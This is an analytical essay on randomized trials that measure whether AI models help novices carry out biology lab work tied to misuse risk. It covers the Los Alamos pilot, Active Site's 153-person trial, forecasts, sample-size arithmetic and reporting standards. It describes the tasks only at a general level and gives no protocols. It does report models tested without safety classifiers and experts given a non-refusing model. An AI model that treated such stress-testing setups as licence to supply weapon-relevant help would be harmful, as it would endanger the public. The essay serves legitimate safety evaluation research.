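The AI models that greatly improved novices' scores on written biology tests helped novices much less in the laboratory. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 5.2% of the participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The participants with models still got further on most individual steps. A later study of their chat logs found that the models often gave wrong advice, so newer models might help more, but no published trial has tested this.

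### Ten employees at Los Alamos

The first laboratory trial was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers gave ten employees three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

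On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers then tested the samples and found the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. If o1 made no difference, its group would still come out ahead on this last measure half the time. With only five people in each group, the groups would have had to differ by at least four successes for a result to be statistically significant.

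The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers wrote, but they are equally consistent with no uplift. An expert offered brief help to anyone who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot, because it let the researchers watch people attempt the later stages, but it probably raised the success rate. The control group needed help more often, so the help may also have hidden part of the model's effect. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the two groups well.

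The pilot was more useful for showing what goes wrong when people work with models. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but participants said that reading its long answers slowed them down.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

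Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Most participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, and about a third studied another scientific or technical subject. They were novices at laboratory work, but many knew some biology. A random member of the public would probably have done worse with or without a model.

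There were three core tasks, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- cell culture, which means growing human cells and keeping them alive
- molecular cloning, which here means assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself

Participants also did a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing all of them did not produce a dangerous virus.

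The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. This is closer to an attacker's situation than a written test is, although an attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and buy the materials, which the researchers provided.

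The 77 people in the treatment arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as well as the internet. At the start, these models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available for roughly the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Before random assignment, all participants took the same four-hour lesson on using AI models.

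The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the 76 people in the control arm. Four of them later admitted to occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### How far can the design be trusted?

Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, recording their main outcome and planned analysis before it began. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on, so the staff who assessed them didn't know who had used a model.

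After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production, because the limited material they had given participants made the original one too hard to reach. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one that works better when few people succeed. They made both changes before they knew who had been in which arm, so it would have been difficult to favour either arm.

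One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI developers, and it had a representative on the advisory board. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The industry has an obvious interest in a finding of little uplift, but the blinding and the pre-registered outcome left little room for that interest to affect the measurements. The developers' own trials give outsiders much less protection against such bias.

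### The results

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

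The main outcome was whether a person succeeded at all three core tasks. Four people with models did, compared with five people without them. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of the models. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not enable an additional 10 or 20 in every 100 such novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the ratio of success rates, because the models could still have more than doubled a very low rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, so the trial had less statistical power than they intended.

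The models probably helped with cell culture. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result calls for some caution because the researchers tested several tasks in two overlapping sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests. Comparing everyone assigned to each group is also more reliable, since people may drop out for reasons related to whether they had a model.

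### A null result and a positive trend

Active Site reports in its own summary of the trial that the models gave no significant advantage on the core tasks and that the results "suggest a positive trend".

These statements are compatible because the main outcome counts only the nine people who finished everything, so chance could have greatly affected the result. One more success among the people with models would have made the two groups' rates almost identical, and two more would have given the people with models the higher rate.

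The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. More people with models than without completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than they may seem because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a model that only helped people get started could produce a lead at many later steps. Some early steps also required very little, such as starting a task or requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones.

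Each task also had a pre-registered milestone partway through, and these milestones are a more cautious measure. People with models did better on three of the four and about the same on virus production (13.0% against 13.2%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

A model can help many people start and make progress without getting more of them through the hardest part. To achieve the main outcome, participants had to finish molecular cloning, which only 12 people with models and 14 without them did. With so few people getting past cloning, the models could not raise the main outcome by much, even if they helped a lot with cell culture.

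Active Site explains the low overall success rate by multiplying the chances of success at the three tasks, which is valid only if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. If that were true, about 2% of participants with models and 1% of those without would have finished all three. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the successes were concentrated in the same people. This is partly because participants had to finish cell culture before attempting virus production, but ability probably mattered too. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, about as large a difference as having a model made. The main outcome therefore depends on a few unusually able people, and random assignment can easily put one or two more of them in one arm.

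### The later estimate of 1.4

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with rough assumptions about how large an effect could be and updates them with the data. The model also used the results of each task to help estimate the effects for the others, and it accounted for differences in participants' skill.

Access to AI models multiplied the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions behind the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range, and about an 86% probability that the models helped at all.

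The estimated uplift for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35; the figure of 1.42 does not describe the whole sequence. The estimate for the core tasks is above 1, even though fewer people finished them with models than without, because the analysis also used results from tasks where people with models did better. That is reasonable if models help in similar ways across tasks. It is less convincing if cloning is a special case, and the chat logs are some evidence that it is.

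The estimate is still compatible with the main result. If the models really raised the chance of finishing the core tasks from 6.6% to 9.4%, a ratio of 1.42, about seven of the 77 people with models would succeed on average, but about one trial in seven would have four successes or fewer. The researchers chose the analysis behind the estimate after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it should count for less than the pre-registered one. The evidence most plausibly suggests a modest benefit, but it is quite possible that there was none.

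### The same models on paper and at the bench

The written trials could not show whether uplift had grown because models improved or because the tasks became easier for a model to help with. The laboratory trial helps here because both it and the written trial by Zhang and colleagues gave novices o3 and Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without on the written questions, while the best estimate of uplift on a typical laboratory task was 1.4 times.

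Part of this gap exists because the control arm did well at cell culture. More than half succeeded, so even a perfect success rate with models would have given a ratio of only 1.8. Fewer than a fifth of the control arm succeeded at cloning, virus production or measuring RNA, which left room for a large ratio, but the observed ratios on those tasks were between 0.85 and 1.58. The intervals are wide and the two trials recruited different people, but the comparison suggests that the kind of task greatly affects measured uplift.

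The laboratory trial also supports Anthropic's assumption that a gain on a written plan would shrink in practice, and it gives no reason to think that written trials understate what novices can do in a laboratory. It can't show whether Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times was right, because it measured a different task.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the survey, which included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were their median forecasts for the share of participants who would finish all three core tasks:

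| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts were between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected the models to help and overestimated how many novices would succeed.

The forecasters were more clearly wrong about the number of successes than about the relative effect of the models. Their medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the 7 points at the top of the trial's interval, but the ratio they imply, 2.25, is consistent with the trial's results. The virologists overestimated the success rates most, yet their forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the later Bayesian estimate for the core tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so the match may be a coincidence.

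The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It defined a large outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters raised their median estimate to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. They evidently thought that such trials are informative about the risk, but that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would not mean a fivefold increase in outbreaks. This seems reasonable, since outbreaks can also start with laboratory accidents, which don't require a novice using a model, and an attacker needs more than three laboratory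 skills. The estimates are still opinions about a very rare event, so I would not put much weight on the exact values.

### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing a task or watching others do it. A model can describe how to handle living cells, but a beginner may still contaminate them or fail to notice that they look unhealthy. This explanation fits the finding that participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

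The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people with only the internet learned to do it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. The molecular cloning results were much further from their assumptions. They had expected models to raise the success rate from about 59% to 86%, but it was 18% without models and 16% with them.

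Cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and they frequently made mistakes. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

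In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer study of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. An illustration in the post shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong materials and method for a cloning task, and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. It also shows the accuracy of advice rising between the two dates.

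This is a better explanation for why the models helped so little than for why so few people succeeded. The control arm received no chatbot advice, and over 90% of its members still failed to finish the core tasks. The difficulty of the work, the limited time and a lack of practical skill probably all contributed. If models stopped making mistakes, more novices might succeed, but at some point, which nobody has measured, a lack of practical skill would hold them back again.

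If a lack of hands-on skill had been the only barrier, the 2025 result would be fairly reassuring about the models of 2026, because people learn manual skills at about the same speed from year to year. It is much less reassuring because bad advice from the models was also part of the problem, and the quality of that advice can change with every release.

Even correct advice would produce uplift only if participants used it well. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Between the second and last weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

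Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is expert judgement rather than measurement, and draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. The trial gives their argument mixed support. More than half of the participants learned cell culture on their own, but only nine out of 153 completed all the core tasks. A determined attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, and some of the participants who failed might have succeeded with a few more months.

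### Newer models, experts and the UK's research

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied an earlier stage, writing the protocol. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This finding doesn't show how many novices could carry out such a protocol, or how many could have found a good one without a model. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public studies of practical laboratory work as rare, and as either very small or short, citing the institute's report, the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic.

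As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with trained biologists. The best public evidence on practical uplift therefore concerns novices using models that are more than a year old. One of the trial's senior authors points out that outside companies may need months to build tools that make a model more useful (METR, 2026). A trial that ends soon after a model's release would miss that part of the uplift.

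Active Site says it wants to repeat the trial and suggests extending the method to PhD students and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those increases are small given how quickly models have improved, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark results have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

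Repeating the trial with the same tasks would change little besides the models. It would still need a new control arm, because the new novices might be more or less able than the 2025 participants. Adding a third arm with the 2025 models would be even better, if their developers still offered them.

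## What do researchers dispute about the method?

When researchers repeat a trial a year later, the task is the same, but the models have changed, search engines show more AI-written text, and the new participants have had another year of practice with chatbots. Most researchers accept that such problems exist. They disagree more about what a trial is for, how strict its statistics should be, and whether to test beginners or trained biologists.

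Paskov and colleagues compiled a list of nine problems from interviews with 16 people, out of 53 they approached in the summer of 2025. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the list mostly reflects the experience of people at universities and independent institutes.

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. The Code of Practice also refers to internal and external validity, but Paskov and colleagues use internal validity more narrowly, for whether the model caused the difference between the arms. A trial has construct validity if it measures what the researchers mean to measure. Paskov and colleagues also rate each problem as familiar, altered or new. A problem is familiar if the usual remedies still mostly work, altered if other trials have faced it but the usual remedies fall short, and new if earlier trials offer little or no precedent.

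| Problem | Validity threatened | How new | Main remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task covers only some routes to an attack | Construct | Familiar | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Control arms live in a world full of AI | Construct | Altered | Agreed conventions for control arms |
| Researchers can't recruit the people they care about | External | Familiar | Studying gradual product launches |
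| Users differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | Altered | Training, and balancing the arms by skill |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | New | Fixed model versions |
| The control arm gets help from AI | Internal | Altered | Monitoring and separating the arms |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Internal, external | Altered | Later statistical analysis |
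| Reports leave out important details | External | Familiar | Different levels of access for different readers |
| Results go out of date | External | Familiar | Agreed reference points |

These ratings are informed judgements. Two of the researchers made them separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The ratings suggest that much of the difficulty is not specific to AI. Medicine, psychology and economics have long experience with recruitment and documentation, and Paskov and colleagues think uplift research makes far too little use of it.

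### Does the trial measure the right thing?

An attacker can choose among many routes, but a trial usually fixes one. Suppose a model helps with one route out of five. Researchers who pick a route at random will find no uplift four times out of five, while an attacker can look for the route where the model helps most. Finding uplift on one route is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is dangerous than finding no uplift is evidence that it is safe.

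An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study also doubted whether its simulated environments were realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. Several interviewees wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would cover more routes and spread the cost. One suggested that, before a trial, researchers ask specialists how well each task represents the real activity and record what a given result would mean. This seems wise, because people judge a task less fairly once they know who its result favours. But a public library would make it easier for participants to look up the answers, as a few did on one of the written tests in 2026.

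The tools available to the control group determine what a trial measures. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic has defined its comparison as "2023 level online resources", which excludes most AI-written search results. That comparison helps show how much chatbots have changed the risk since 2023. Giving the control group today's internet, including its AI summaries, shows how much risk one more model would add.

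Both questions are reasonable, but the second can hide a gradual increase. Suppose each new model makes success 1.3 times as likely as the last one did, and a developer worries only about a doubling. After five releases, success would be 3.7 times as likely as at the start, but no single comparison would have shown a doubling. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. The simplest protection is to report results against a fixed reference point as well as the current one.

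### Did the model cause the difference?

The only problem that Paskov and colleagues rate as new is that a model can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse far more requests while a team was preparing a study. The team could no longer get the earlier version.

If only some participants receive a model update during a trial, those in the treatment arm no longer all get the same treatment. If everyone receives it at once, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the result doesn't measure the effect of a single version. This happened in Active Site's laboratory trial, where GPT-5 arrived near the end. Developers could prevent the problem by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study. That takes little effort compared with recruiting hundreds of people, so this newest problem may be one of the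 easiest to solve. Developers who test their own models before release can keep the test version unchanged.

Contamination is harder to prevent. Participants in the control arm may secretly use a chatbot or pick up tips from someone in the other arm. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, scheduling the arms at different times, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. The bonuses that keep participants motivated also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

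If people in the control arm secretly use the model, the trial will underestimate how much the model helps. Suppose 6% of people succeed with only the internet and 12% with a model. If a fifth of the control arm uses the model and gets its full benefit, 7.2% of that arm will succeed, and the measured gain will shrink from 6 percentage points to 4.8.

Participants also know whether they have a model, and no remedy changes that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, which removes differences in convenience but doesn't hide who has the model. Participants' enthusiasm about having the model distorts a measurement of how good its advice is, but it belongs in an estimate of what would happen after release, because a real attacker would also know that they were using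 AI.

### When people refuse to work without AI

A control arm can also fail because people don't want to be in it. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to update its study of software developers. The first study, using data from February to June 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second study that August, which eventually included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

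Developers increasingly declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

Trials probably understate AI's usefulness when developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

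METR estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so reluctance to work without AI may not be the only reason developers stayed out of the study.

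Misuse trials avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI best. METR is considering fixed tasks for the same reason. But most misuse trials keep each person in one arm for the whole study, and METR expects that design to lead more people to refuse to take part. Someone who might agree to do one task without AI may not agree to eight weeks. If the people who rely on AI most stay away, the trial loses those who might have gained the most from it. Higher pay and shorter studies would reduce refusals, though a shorter study also gives participants less time to learn.

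### How many people does a trial need?

Paskov and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of validity, whether the data are strong enough to support the statistical conclusion. They say their interviewees raised other concerns. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it, and the wide uncertainty intervals in the published trials suggest that it should be included.

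Suppose that 6% of people with only the internet complete a laboratory task, which is close to the rate in Active Site's trial, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 12%. The number of people they need in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.06 and 0.12. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The first term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.162, and the denominator is 0.0036, which gives 353 people per arm. A common refinement uses the average of the two rates to set the threshold for significance, which raises the number to 356 per arm, or 712 in total.

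The same refined calculation gives very different numbers for other trials:

| Success with internet only | Success with model | Level of the test | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 21% | 5% | About 80 |
| 6% | 12% | 5% | 356 |
| 7.2% (a fifth of the arm cheats) | 12% | 5% | About 590 |
| 6% | 12% | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 1% | 7% | 5% | About 170 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | About 2,300 |

A trial with about 80 people per arm, like Active Site's, can reliably detect only a rise to about 21% or more, which is more than a threefold uplift. It has at best about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling. A trial with 712 people on Active Site's schedule would take more than 110,000 hours of participants' time, which helps explain why nobody has run one.

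Choosing a harder task doesn't always make a smaller trial possible. The Los Alamos team recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. This reduces the number of participants needed if the model still raises the success rate by 6 percentage points. But if the model only doubles a success rate of 1%, the trial needs thousands of participants. The team also suggests adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that a model might help people notice. This could make the model's effect easier to detect, but the trial would then partly measure how well people cope with invented obstacles.

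The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. This is sensible for a study that claims AI makes office workers more productive, but in a misuse trial it would make real dangers easier to miss. With 356 people per arm, the stricter threshold would cut the chance of detecting a doubling from 80% to about 50%.

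To show that a model is safe, a developer needs a test that can rule out an uplift large enough to matter. The guidelines mention this approach, called equivalence testing, as an option. If the true success rate were 6% in both arms, a trial with about 250 people per arm would have an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval whose upper end was below a gain of 6 percentage points. Ruling out a gain of 3 points would take about four times as many people. A developer couldn't pass this test just by running a small trial, because the wide interval would include dangerous effects.

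### Should trials test hypotheses or describe what people do?

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers reject statistical power and formal hypothesis tests as goals for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record every participant's mistakes at each stage and give observations of how people use the model as much weight as the quantitative results. They also want people to attempt every stage of a task even if they failed an earlier one, so that results for the later stages don't depend on the few who got that far.

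The best argument for this view is that an explanation stays useful longer than a success rate. Active Site's main result applies to the models of 2025. The later finding that those models often gave bad advice is more useful for thinking about future models, because anyone can check whether a newer model gives better advice on the same questions. Descriptions can also lead to ideas for safeguards. After watching a model confuse people about their equipment, the Los Alamos researchers proposed that models could refuse to give beginners specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines.

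They also point out that a trial takes weeks or months, so nobody can run one for every release. They propose running a few large studies to find out exactly where models help people, then turning those moments into automated tests for later models. This would combine the realism of a trial with the low cost of a benchmark, provided newer models help people at the same points as older ones.

The argument for pre-registered tests is that the people who run the trials often have an interest in the result. With hours of recordings and dozens of measures, a developer can find some pattern that makes its model look harmless, and a critic can find one that makes it look dangerous. Choosing one main outcome in advance prevents this. Observation, like red-teaming, also can't show what would have happened without the model.

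The argument from human variety is weaker than it looks, because differences between people are the reason to assign them at random and to recruit many of them. These differences affect descriptive studies too, since one group of five people may behave differently from the next. The Los Alamos researchers accept that larger studies are better. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, their rule of thumb is to have at least 100 people in the treatment arm, so that the study can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing no such success. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people.

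They also write that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from these studies. That was already doubtful when they published the paper in December 2025. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had compared the result of its Opus 4 trial with a numerical limit to help it decide on safeguards.

In practice, one trial can do both. The guidelines call for a single main outcome chosen in advance, but also for chat logs, interviews and screen recordings. They recommend reporting an estimate of the effect with its interval rather than sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant". The real disagreement is about small studies. Researchers running a ten-person pilot should describe what they saw and report a wide interval, and neither side has a good reason to treat the result as conclusive.

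### Should researchers test novices or experts?

Researchers who run other kinds of trials also use substitutes for the people they want to learn about. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. But misuse researchers couldn't recruit real attackers on any budget, so they have to decide which kind of attacker worries them most.

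The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they could. A country of 100 million people with 100,000 trained biologists would then have about 100 untrained would-be attackers and probably no trained ones. With these invented numbers, a biologist would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk.

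A factor of 1,000 is conceivable, though, because a novice's chance of completing a whole attack may be close to zero. A trained attacker might also do more damage. Past cases don't support a focus on novices alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

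Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model long before beginners do. If regulators wait until novices succeed in a trial, the warning may come years late. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Experts seemed to gain more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though the experts, unlike the students, had a version of the model that didn't refuse. But the experienced programmers in METR's first study were slower with AI, perhaps because people who are already good at a task have little to gain from a mediocre assistant.

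Experts are hard to compare because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience may both count as experts. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each person's results with and without the model. Meta's cyber trial also did this, but in a crossover design half the participants use the model first. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, this design needs only about a fifth as many participants as one with two separate groups. It works less well if people learn something from the model in the first task and use it in the second. For long laboratory projects, it may also be impossible to find two equally difficult tasks.

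The choice between novices and experts as participants should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Anthropic had good reason to switch to experts once it had protected its models against misuse by novices. For a model whose weights anyone can download, novices matter more, because the developer can't add protections later.

### Do trials understate what practised users could do?

Participants often miss what a model can do, as did those in Active Site's trial who never uploaded an image. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues consulted said participants use AI less than researchers expect, although some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot to search the internet.

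One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that safety researchers often confuse how well people do with a model today and how well they will do after several years of practice. A trial shows current performance, but a developer about to release a model also needs to know how well people will do later. For that purpose, most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought participants should have training or already be familiar with AI.

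This suggests that trials understate the long-term risk, but other features tend to make them overstate it. For example, Active Site gave participants a laboratory and models without safety classifiers. Participants in its trial who used models more were also not clearly better at cell culture, but people who are struggling may ask for more help, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of practice.

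Researchers could find out by also randomly assigning half of each arm to several weeks of training with AI on unrelated tasks. If the gap between the arms were much larger among the trained participants than the untrained ones, a trial without training would be a poor guide to the future. The obstacle is again the number of participants. The guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself, or nearly 3,000 for a rise from 6% to 12%.

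### What do the proposed standards require?

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, each scored one, half or zero. Developers have to describe, among other things, the threat a test relates to, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the uncertainty in the scores. They also have to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and how long their staff had to consider the results before release. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, an independent body can check it and publish a statement instead.

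STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test. Its criteria are also written for benchmarks. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task, what training participants had in using AI, and which effects the study was too small to detect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) fills much of that gap with 33 recommendations for designing and reporting trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should publish their plan in advance, measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to an arm, track who actually uses it, and count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Graders shouldn't know which arm the work came from, and researchers should measure how well the graders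 agree. Researchers must also disclose any support from a company whose product they are studying.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also be able to state their main result in one sentence that names the participants, the kind of access to AI, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the effect with its interval. For Active Site's trial, that sentence would be roughly: "Among people with little laboratory experience, access to AI models for eight weeks changed the share who completed the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to +7), compared with internet access alone." Readers cannot write such a sentence for Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5, because the company published neither the scores nor an interval.

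There is little sign that anyone has adopted either standard for uplift trials. The graded report used to illustrate STREAM is invented. The guidelines appeared only weeks before the Mythos 5 card, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for not following them. They also come with a warning that nobody has yet piloted them or shown that they improve research. Active Site met several of the recommendations, including pre-registration and blinded assessment, a year before the guidelines appeared. Medical researchers had long since established both practices, so a careful team can use them without waiting for a standard written for AI.

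Some of the recommendations would also need changes for misuse research. The guidelines call for public sharing of instructions, scoring rubrics and prompts, which could help an attacker if the task were close enough to real misuse. STREAM's independent checks are a better model here, and Paskov and colleagues report similar proposals to give trusted readers more detail than the public. Developers also can't adopt only the easy recommendations, because many depend on each other. For example, publishing a plan in advance gives little protection unless the researchers then report all the outcomes in it. The guidelines are modeled on open-research standards that journals adopted over about ten years, and they anticipate a similar pace.

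## Are uplift trials state of the art or still state of science?

Under German law, a method is state of the art if its practical suitability appears assured, even without a decade of standard-setting. By that test, short planning trials narrowly qualify, long written-task trials fall just short, and wet-lab trials are still state of science. The Code's Glossary instead defines state of the art by the forefront of research, which almost reverses this ranking.

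### How many trials are there?

The number of uplift trials depends on what counts as a trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 studies with human participants, including its own. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Excluding two that could not measure uplift leaves nine. One of the two was a classroom exercise without a control arm, and in the other, three specialists rated a model's answers.

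The list omits Meta's 2024 planning trial and Anthropic's trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Adding these four gives 13 published trials that cover biology, counting the Mythos Preview trial together with the Opus 4.6 trial, whose control group it reused. Three of the 13 took place in a laboratory: Active Site's trial, the Los Alamos pilot, and an eight-person study by Anthropic that, according to Gupta and colleagues, found no evidence of uplift. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists.

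A possible fourteenth is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open models. Reflection ran a small planning trial, but its comparison group used another open model instead of the internet. Such a trial can show whether Beam adds to the risk from models that anyone can already download, but not how much help either model gives beyond a search engine.

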